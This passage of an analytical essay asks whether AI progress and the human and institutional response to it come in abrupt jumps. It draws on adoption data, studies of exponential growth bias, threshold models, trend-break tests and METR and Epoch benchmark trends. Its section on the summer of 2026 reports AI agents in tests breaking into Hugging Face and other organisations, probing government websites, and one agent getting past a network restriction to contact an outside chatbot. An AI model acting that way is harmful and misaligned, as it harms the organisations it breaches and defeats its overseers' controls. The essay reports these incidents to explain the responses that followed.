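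They expect the technology to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. After failures like that, hospitals and regulators want evidence from real use, which takes time to gather however quickly the models improve.

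Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having used AI from relying on it. In an August 2024 survey, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. If it makes those hours 25 percent more productive, total productivity rises by between 0.1 and 0.9 percent. So many people can use AI while its effect on total productivity is too small to notice.

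Those figures are two years old, and AI systems have improved greatly since. Newer data on firms need careful reading because the US Census Bureau changed the question about AI in its regular survey of businesses. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and then it broadened the question to cover any business function. If 10 percent of firms used AI in production and another 8 percent used it only for office work such as drafting emails, the reported share would jump from 10 to 18 percent without any firm changing what it did. Joining the two series therefore produces a trend break caused by the new wording. On the broader question alone, the share continued to rise in 2026, by a few percentage points over eight months, which looks more like an S-curve than a leap.

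McKinsey's 2026 survey provides similar evidence. More large companies were rolling out AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, than a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had not risen. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this result, and it also fits the early part of a J-curve. The result would be the same if many of the projects were not worth the money.

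Software is a harder test for their view, because programmers took up AI early and need no new buildings to use it. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang reported in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity far more than software releases, and that downloads had not risen to match. Amdahl's law shows how that can happen. Suppose writing code is a third of the work behind a release, and the rest is design, testing and deciding what to build. If AI makes coding three times faster, releases rise by only 29 percent, and even instant coding would raise them by only 50 percent. Users would still have no more time than before to try new programs, so their attention would become the next bottleneck.

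These results fit the bottleneck model well, but the size of the bottleneck can change. If AI systems become as good at testing software and choosing features as they are at writing code, the slow two-thirds will shrink, and releases could rise quickly with no further improvement in coding.

### Can AI do the reorganising?

Critics of the comparison with electricity point out that factories had to wait for power lines, motors and new buildings, while AI needs no new physical network because it reaches users through phones and computers they already own. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, a doubling about every eight months. Few technologies have spread that fast, and an estimate of $a$ taken from electric motors would have been far too low.

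The number of users is weak evidence of how much they rely on a product. Revenue is better evidence, because companies rarely keep paying for something they don't use. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, grew several times over between 2024 and 2026, so it is hard to maintain that adoption is slow in every sense. But this growth doesn't yet show that customers have gained from what they bought. Firms also spent heavily on computers in the 1980s, and David set out to explain the weak productivity that followed.

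The more fundamental half of the objection is that AI might itself shorten the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself, an AI system might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft the new procedures and train the staff.

How much AI could shorten the delay depends on what causes it. Suppose a firm needs five years to reorganise. If design, software and training take four of those years, and AI makes that work almost instant, the firm needs only one year. If negotiating with staff, satisfying regulators and winning customers' trust take four years instead, the firm still needs those four. The data on firms suggest that these slower tasks currently account for a large part of the delay, but the data come from a time when AI agents were new and people still did most of the reorganising.

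In 2002, More expected human habits and institutions to slow change until close to the end, when better technology would remove that constraint and practice would catch up. In that case, he said, Kurzweil's formulas might overstate the early progress and understate the last stages.

When a delay ends in this way, the change is more abrupt than it would have been with no delay. Suppose practice runs ten years behind a technology that doubles every two years, so people use only 1/32 of what is available. If AI then helps them close the whole gap in two years, what they use grows 64-fold while the technology itself only doubles.

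## Does human response to change come in jumps?

A firm can fall years behind a technology because it has buildings and procedures to replace. People also fall behind because they underestimate how fast the technology is growing, a mistake psychologists call exponential growth bias and have measured since the 1970s. People who make this mistake are likely to respond late, and may then have to change abruptly.

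### Underestimating exponential growth

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment in 1975. They showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. At the same growth rate, it would reach about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of the participants gave a number less than half the correct one, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Someone who added the last yearly increase, 93, five times would have answered 613.

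Most people draw a slight curve rather than an exactly straight line. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, described earlier participants as applying a constant growth factor that was far too small. The participants used roughly $e^{\beta b}$ when the true factor was $e^b$, with $\beta$ usually below 0.2. At $\beta = 0.2$, people treat a quantity that doubles every year as if it grew by 15 percent a year, so they expect it to take five years to double.

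How much people underestimate exponential growth depends on how it is presented. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), participants estimated how many cases of an infectious disease there would be after 30 days, starting from 974. The median answer was 15,000 when the growth was given as 26 percent a day, and 256,000 when it was given as doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct answer was about a million in both cases. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people each judged 20 charts. They underestimated most on linear axes and came close to the right value on log axes. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that the bias also shrank when the numbers fell instead of rising. People might therefore judge the pace of computing better from the falling price of a calculation than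 from the rising number of calculations per dollar.

Mistakes like these are associated with how households borrow and save. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, Stango and Zinman report that when a stream of loan payments implied an interest rate of 50 percent, the typical consumer underestimated the rate by about 30 percentage points. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) controlled for many other differences between households and still found that those with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. This is a correlation, and an unmeasured trait such as impatience could contribute to both the bias and the behaviour.

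Experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic tested cause and effect more directly. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans how many cases there had been on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They remembered the growth as nearly linear and underestimated it by 45.7 percent, so people can misperceive even growth they have just lived through.

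In a further experiment, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Some guessed the number 15 days ahead in one go, while others first made four intermediate guesses. Those who made intermediate guesses gave final estimates 173 percent higher and were more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown. The experiment shows that a better sense of growth can change what people say they want, but it doesn't show how many of them then stayed at home.

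People also underestimate what they would gain by slowing the growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, cutting the daily growth rate from 26 to 9 percent would have prevented about 986,000 cases, but participants' median estimate was 8,600. According to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), most participants' estimates of the cases prevented were smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts, so they would have undervalued early action even by their own forecasts.

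Lammers and colleagues cite studies in which the bias persisted among people who were good at mathematics, and when participants could earn money for correct answers. Officials and investors therefore probably have it too.

### From a late forecast to a surprise

Suppose a technology doubles every year. It stands at 1 today and rose by 0.5 over the past year. Until a planner next looks at the figures, she expects it to keep rising by 0.5 a year.

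| Years until she looks again | Her forecast | Actual value | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 32 | 9 |
| 10 | 6 | 1,024 | 171 |

If she revises her forecast every year, the technology is always a third better than she expected. This fits Jurvetson's claim in *Accelerating Change and Societal Shock* that exponential progress "perpetually pierces the linear presumptions of our intuition". Her surprise is the same size every year, so it has no knee. If she revises only after five years, she finds a ninefold gap and may have to change all her plans at once, even though nothing unusual happened to the technology in the fifth year.

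Whether a whole society jumps in this way depends on when people revise their beliefs. The overall response changes gradually if planners look at the figures in different years, as it does when professions switch independently, but it jumps if a piece of news makes them all look in the same week. The bias explains why beliefs fall behind, but not why people correct them together. They may do so because they all hear the same news or because they watch each other.

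### A riot that depends on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) modelled groups in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He mostly discussed riots, where a larger crowd makes arrest less likely, but he also applied the model to strikes, voting and new technology. In a Korean village, for example, women may wait to adopt birth control until enough of their neighbours have.

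His example has 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

Suppose someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1. The first window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. No opinion poll could tell the two crowds apart, even though only one riots. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

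This is the best argument that a response can be both abrupt and unpredictable. Earlier examples of thresholds relied on a technology reaching a certain price or quality, but here the outcome depends on one person even though nothing in the outside world changes.

The model also shows how smooth technical progress can set off a sudden response. If $F(r)$ is the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than $r$, and a share $r(t)$ has acted by step $t$, then

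$$r(t+1) = F(r(t))$$

The process stops when $F(r) = r$. Take a large population whose thresholds form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A technology gets a little better every year, so everyone becomes slightly readier to adopt it, and the average threshold falls by one point a year. Granovetter's rule gives these results:

| Year | Average threshold | Share that ends up adopting |
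|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 24% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 21% | almost 100% |

In the first four years, each group of new adopters persuades too few others to keep the process going, but in the fifth year it persuades just enough. This is a knee in the response that does not depend on the choice of chart axes. A forecaster who knew everyone's thresholds could predict the year it occurs, but people may not know their own thresholds until they have to act.

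In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that the unpredictability is less robust than the abruptness. In Granovetter's model, a person with threshold 2 never joins while only one other person is rioting. Macy and Evtushenko made joining a matter of chance and also let rioters go home. At one of the noise levels they used, a person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter has a 45 percent chance of joining in each round. The altered crowd has two such people, so the riot is unlikely to stall for long. This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability, because no single missing person was decisive any more.

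Randomness also set off riots in groups that had too few instigators to start one under Granovetter's rule. So the two-crowd example may exaggerate how much depends on one person, though large cascades remain possible. Macy and Evtushenko also note that in the 1978 article Granovetter did not test his model on real behaviour.

### An experiment on tipping points

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost some if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name.

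The researchers then introduced confederates who stuck to a new name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 percent of the members. They failed in all five, and by the end an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the other members switched. Where confederates made up 25 to 27 percent of the group, between 72 and 100 percent of the other members switched.

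The largest minority that failed made up 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 percent. In a group of 24, those shares are five people and six. In one of the five comparisons, adding a single confederate turned failure into success, much as in Granovetter's example. In *The 25% Revolution*, Centola told Scientific American that campaigners see little effect at 24 percent and cannot tell how close they are to succeeding.

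The 25 percent figure applies only to this game. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect it to hold for all social conventions, and in their model the necessary minority grows when people remember more of their past encounters. The participants' only reason to prefer one name to another was to match their partner. Someone deciding whether to trust a medical AI system, or whether to give up a trade, cares about much more than what others are doing.

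The experiment also did not test whether change is sudden in time. It compared groups with minorities of different sizes and found that a small difference in size could decide the outcome. A real minority might take decades to grow from 21 to 25 percent, and even in groups where the minority succeeded, members changed over many rounds. A gradual trend produces a sudden change only if people also react to each other quickly relative to the trend.

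### Governments that wait and then lurch

Governments have their own reasons to move in jumps. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once. They called this punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Politicians can attend to only a few problems at a time, so they leave the rest to specialists, agencies and companies that are mostly content with existing policy. Changing a policy also requires agreement from many people who could block the change. Pressure builds without effect until something draws wider attention to the problem, and politicians then make up for years of neglect. In one of their cases, a small circle of supporters ran American nuclear power policy for years but lost control of it once other politicians,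 regulators and courts took an interest.

Jones and Baumgartner later found statistical support in budgets. For *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they calculated the yearly change in each category of American federal spending since the late 1940s. If officials responded in proportion to many independent pressures, the changes should roughly form a bell curve. Instead, they found far more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would contain, and fewer moderate ones.

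As an illustration, suppose that 95 percent of yearly changes come from a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percent, and the other 5 percent from a wide one with a standard deviation of 30 percent. The combined changes have a standard deviation of 7.3 percent. In a single bell curve with that spread, a category would gain or lose more than 22 percent about once in 370 years. In the mixture, this happens about once in 43 years. Changes of less than 3 percent are also twice as common as the single bell curve implies. An observer would see many quiet years and be badly unprepared for the large changes.

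This pattern could arise even if governments don't overreact to smooth pressure, because outside events may also come in jumps. A war can double a defence budget that had not been neglected before. The best answer to this objection comes from *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003), in which Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen compared several American institutions. Extreme changes were more common where acting took more effort and agreement, so they were much more common in budgets than in elections. If outside events caused all the jumps, the difficulty of acting should not matter so much.

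In his argument with Kurzweil, More expected slow institutions to make change gradual. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, the rules that slow a government down can also let pressure build for a larger change later. But a distribution of yearly changes leaves out the order of the years, so it can't show how much pressure had built up before each jump or help anyone predict the next one.

### ChatGPT

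The response to AI has made at least one clear jump without a comparable jump in capability before it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced five days later that a million people had signed up. Newspapers, schools and rival companies reacted within weeks. Yet according to OpenAI's launch post, the underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year.

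The model had become much easier to use. Anyone with a browser could now type a question and get an answer without paying or writing code. OpenAI had also trained the model further in conversation, which made it more helpful but not much more capable. Users then posted their conversations publicly, which, in Granovetter's terms, suddenly gave millions of people with low thresholds something to imitate.

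Publicity and easy access don't guarantee such a welcome. Two weeks earlier, Meta had put Galactica, a language model for scientists, on a public website, but withdrew the demonstration after three days because critics showed that the model invented facts. ChatGPT also invented facts. The comparison is imperfect because Meta had presented Galactica as an aid to science, where such errors matter more. Still, it would have been hard to predict such different receptions from the two systems' capabilities alone.

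A chart of AI capability from 2022 would therefore not have shown when the public would respond. The technology had been capable enough for some months, and the date of the response depended on a product launch. Capability still mattered, since people would soon have tired of a chatbot that could not hold a conversation.

### The summer of 2026

A cluster of responses in 2026 is harder to explain, because capability, incidents and publicity all changed within a few months. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that agents in one of its tests had probably carried it out. In an investigation that August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

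Other companies and governments then acted in quick succession. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for the industry to coordinate its speed. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as self-policing. Gizmodo reported that Trump named Jay Clayton in early October to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

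Some of these steps were responses to capability. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. This is the kind of threshold that defenders of the knee have in mind, because the company had defined the level beforehand and changed its behaviour when the model might have reached it.

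Other steps followed from incidents. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites. The two agencies gave different causes for the pause within days of it, so a historian will struggle to sort a whole summer of decisions by cause.

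The best evidence for the role of publicity comes from Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Public concern about such breaches began in July, so it followed the disclosures rather than the first breach. But not every response followed publicity. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was already investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

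The Hugging Face attack is the most plausible common trigger, because it gave many people the same reason to act at the same time. Rising capability made such an attack possible, and publicity spread the response beyond the companies involved. With only one cluster of events, we can't tell how much the attack, capability and publicity each contributed. The companies also watched each other, as Altman's promise to match Anthropic's shows, so fewer people independently changed their minds than the number of responses suggests.

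The direction of these responses would have been hard to predict. In February, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but six months later it paused some of its training. By mid-September, Trump had dismissed the idea of AI guardrails. Two weeks later he signed the accord, and the same day promised never to "stifle" AI.

It is also unclear whether the responses will last. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than three weeks before the next incident. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had then shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The summer's caution will have been temporary if companies return to their earlier pace by the end of the year, but it may mark a break in how the industry works if the auditors get real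 powers and the pauses recur.

### A date for the singularity from a count of papers

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, the programmer Cam Pedersen (2026) tried to measure the acceleration of human response directly by asking which of five series about AI were heading for infinity at a finite date. The series were scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models; the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the share of code AI writes for users of the programming assistant Copilot; and the number of AI papers about "emergence", the appearance of unexpected abilities.

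He fitted a hyperbola to each series:

$$y = \frac{k}{t_s - t} + c$$

Here $t_s$ is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. For each candidate date, he found the best-fitting $k$ and $c$ and recorded how well the curve matched the data. If the points lie on a straight line, the fit keeps improving as $t_s$ moves further into the future, because a hyperbola with a very distant end date is almost straight. If the points curve upward enough, the fit is best at some finite date.

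Only the count of papers had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. When Pedersen left that series out, the date moved to the edge of the range he had searched, while leaving out any other series changed nothing. He concluded that machines improve at a constant rate and that human excitement about them is accelerating towards a "social singularity". He called the exercise "unhinged" and listed many of its weaknesses, but he drew serious conclusions from it about politics and work.

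The test can't distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential, because an exponential also curves upward and some hyperbola with a finite date will fit it better than a straight line. Suppose the number of papers doubles every two years and Pedersen has six years of data. The best-fitting hyperbola puts $t_s$ about three and a half years after the last data point. If he repeats the fit five years later on the latest six years, the date moves forward by five years, just as the apparent knee moves on a linear chart. To show that the count was hyperbolic, he would have had to find that a hyperbola fitted it better than an exponential.

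The series for machines had little chance of passing even this test. Pedersen took the logarithm of the number of tokens per dollar before fitting it, because the values spanned five orders of magnitude. The logarithm turns any exponential into a straight line, so the "linear" result for prices could mean that the number of tokens a dollar buys grows by a constant factor each year. He did not do this for the number of papers. If both series were exponential, his treatment would make the prices look steady and the papers explosive.

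MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they are bound to flatten however fast the underlying systems improve. A model that goes from 90 to 95 percent has halved its errors but gains only five points on the chart. Pedersen rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, which is harmless in itself because $k$ and $c$ adjust to any such change of units. The share of code written with Copilot also has a ceiling and must flatten too, and he had only two data points for it.

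The remaining evidence is how often the word "emergence" appears in papers, which is a narrow measure of human attention. The count rises if researchers publish more papers overall or if the word becomes fashionable. Dividing by the total number of AI papers would correct for the field's growth, but the result would still measure the attention of researchers, not of voters, workers or investors.

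Pedersen also lists signs of a wider response. Employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025 and attributed about 55,000 of them, or 5 percent, to AI. He cites a Harvard Business Review finding that companies were cutting jobs because of what AI might do, not what it had done. If that is right, some employers act once their confidence in a forecast passes a threshold. They could act years before the technology is ready, or lay people off for a capability that never arrives.

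## Have technology trends broken, and how can a break be detected?

Pedersen compared his curves with straight lines, which made ordinary exponential growth look like acceleration. Economists have stricter tests for a change in a trend, because they often need to know whether growth or inflation has departed from its earlier trend. Researchers can apply these tests to a technology by taking the logarithms of the data and checking whether the slope changes.

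### One line or two

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a date that the analyst names in advance. She fits one straight line to all the logged data, squares the distance from each point to the line and adds up the squares to get $S_1$. She then fits one line to the points before the date and another to the points after it, which gives a second total, $S_2$. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so she has to check whether the error falls by more than chance would explain:

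$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of data points, 2 is the number of extra parameters a second line needs (a height and a slope), and 4 is the total number of parameters in the two lines.

Suppose ten yearly measurements give $S_1 = 1.2$ and $S_2 = 0.4$, so $F$ is 6.0. If the trend had never changed, $F$ would exceed 5.1 by chance only one time in twenty, so this is fairly good evidence of a change. If the second line had cut the error only to $S_2 = 0.6$, $F$ would be 3.0 and the evidence would be weak.

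A high $F$ can come from a jump as well as a trend break, because the second line may start higher but run parallel to the first. To tell a jump from a trend break, the analyst has to compare the two slopes.

### When the date comes from the data

Most people who claim a break have looked at the chart first and picked the date where the line seems to bend. This makes them overconfident. An analyst who ran ten independent tests on a trend that never changed, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

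Donald Andrews worked out a correction in 1993. The analyst runs Chow's test at every date in the middle of the series, often the middle 70 percent, and compares the highest $F$ with a stricter threshold. In the usual case, with a long series, that threshold is about 5.9 instead of 3.0. A regression on time needs a slightly different table, but the threshold rises there too. If it rose in the same proportion for the ten measurements above, $F$ would have to exceed about 10, and 6.0 would no longer be enough.

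Andrews left out the ends of the series because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. His method therefore can't find a break in the last three years of a 20-year series, where people usually see a knee.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. A computer tries every way of cutting the series into segments, finds the cuts with the lowest total error, and tests whether one more cut lowers the error by more than chance would. The test is needed because more cuts always improve the fit.

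In their simplest form, all these tests assume that the error in one year is unrelated to the error in the next. That is often false for technology. A record stands until somebody beats it, so one lucky result can keep a series above its trend line for years and look like a break. Statisticians can correct for this, but the corrections work best with more data than most technology series have.

### Jumps in the historical record

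AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for jumps rather than changes of slope. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity stands at 600, has been rising by two a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

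The researchers examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one large jump. But many of these jumps came from patchy data, where the earlier trend was uncertain. The researchers judged that only ten events produced a large jump clearly outside the past trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a clear large jump. The share among technologies in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

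Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that 15 of the trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts, or carries electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. It jumped in 1987 with a new family of materials, then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace called the link between jumps and changes in growth rate a quick observation that needed checking. If the link holds, a jump is a warning that the trend may have broken.

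A trend can also break without a clear jump. After the invention of printing, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, but the number of books was never far outside the range expected from such noisy data.

Some of the largest jumps came from smooth trends that crossed a threshold. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the record ocean liner in 1909, but it could not fly far. Aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range, and by the time one could cross the ocean without stopping, it was about four times as fast as the record liner. A chart of Atlantic crossing speeds therefore jumps in 1919, but somebody who had followed aircraft speed and range separately could have predicted the jump. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental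 missiles.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve the analyst expects. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend in warship size, it was around 400 years early. But warship size had grown more like a hyperbola, and compared with that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

Measuring jumps in years of past progress makes them look rare in fast trends. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, so the atomic bomb, thousands of times more powerful for its weight, was some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. On a trend that doubles every two years, a ten-year jump requires a 32-fold improvement, and a hundred-year jump requires a factor of about a quadrillion. On one that doubles every four months, even a ten-year jump requires a factor of a billion.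 AI Impacts found no ten-year jumps in chess programs or image recognition. That is weak evidence that AI progress will stay smooth, because a change could be large enough to upset everybody's plans and still equal only two or three years of past progress.

### Computing broke twice

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, with a major break around the Second World War. Mechanical calculators had brought fairly modest gains before the war. Electronic machines then improved so fast that performance plotted on a log axis turns sharply upward. The lower estimate is about 41 doublings, so if nearly all of them came in the 60 years after 1945, performance doubled about every 18 months.

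This change in growth rate is the closest thing to a real knee in the history of computing, because the curve goes from nearly flat to steep at a point that doesn't move when the chart is rescaled. Few people noticed it at the time, and the response came much later, since most households and offices had no computer for decades afterward.

The second break went the other way. As transistors shrank, engineers had been able to lower the voltage, which let chips run faster without getting hotter. In the early 2000s this stopped working, and clock speeds stalled. Chipmakers began to put several processors, called cores, on one chip instead. In the textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson give these growth rates for the performance of a single processor:

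| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Through the 2000s, transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. Chow's test with a date of 2003 would find a clear break in the speed of a single processor but little or no break in the number of transistors. Both results would be right, and which one matters to a user depends on the program. Progress slowed sharply for programs that could use only one core, but much less for programs that could split their work among many.

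### The AI series

Several measures of AI began rising faster around 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch's analysis of data to December 2025, found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. If Epoch picked April 2024 because two lines fitted best there, Andrews's stricter standard applies. Results that arrive after the date is chosen don't need that standard, because they couldn't have influenced the choice. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose about 16 points a year. Most of that period came after Epoch's data ended, so it is good evidence that the faster rate was more than luck.

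It is less clear how much capability each point represents. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a model with a higher benchmark score is usually more capable, but argues that equal increases in score may not be equal increases in capability. If a one-point gain at 150 represents a smaller gain in capability than a one-point gain at 130, the index can speed up while capability doesn't.

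METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 percent horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for this horizon, which differ only in the start date of the data.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
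|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, as it would be if the trend had sped up. But all three rows of the table include the newest models, so together they provide only one piece of evidence for acceleration. Readers also summarise the update differently. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about it, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which implies a doubling every 110 days.

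Estimates of the doubling time for recent years have fallen. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. METR's later estimate of 89 days covers both periods. Models released in late 2025 account for some of the difference, and METR had also changed its tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, also revised its trend for cybersecurity. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it reported that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its own cyber tasks. It also estimated that METR's 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, was doubling every 4.2 months, or about 128 days, which is close to METR's figure for the data since 2023.

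Epoch, METR and AISI all found faster progress, but they tested many of the same models, mostly on tasks with answers that a computer can check. A training method that helped models with such tasks would speed up measured progress in all three. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence of faster progress in coding and mathematics than in work in general.

### How much three models can show

Three models from METR's January table show how uncertain a doubling time can be. GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had 320 minutes.

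The increase from 3.5 to 60 minutes took 713 days, which is 4.1 doublings, or one every 174 days. The increase from 60 to 320 minutes took 273 days, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. Progress seems to have become about 50% faster. Chow's test doesn't work here because two lines through three points fit perfectly, leaving no error to measure.

METR also gave a range for each horizon, 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Between the two models, the horizon doubled every 61 days if the true values were 32 and 729 minutes, and every 400 days if they were 106 and 170. Growth in the second period could therefore have been much faster or much slower than in the first.

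This range is too wide because its extremes require METR to have placed one model far too low and the other far too high, which is unlikely even if the errors are independent. Treating the ranges as 95 percent intervals with independent errors narrows it to about 72 to 259 days. Many of the errors are also shared. If METR overestimated how long people need for its tasks, it overestimated both horizons, and the ratio between them stays the same. Accounting for shared errors would narrow the range further, but only a much narrower range would exclude 174 days. Showing a break in METR's series therefore requires evidence from the other models as well.

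Small corrections can also change the estimated doubling time. In March 2026 METR fixed its method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. If the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell by the full 20 percent and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't change, the second doubling time would rise from 113 to 130 days.

METR's time-horizon scale may be uneven. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks,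 although both are tenfold increases.

Given this, the acceleration in the example looks stronger, because the slow period from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet included most of the easy stretch and the fast period to Claude Opus 4.5 included none of it. An uneven scale can therefore hide a real break as well as create a false one.

### A hyperbola through METR's data

In 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, claimed that METR's horizons were heading for infinity. It fitted the curve

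$$H = \frac{A}{(t_1 - t)^q}$$

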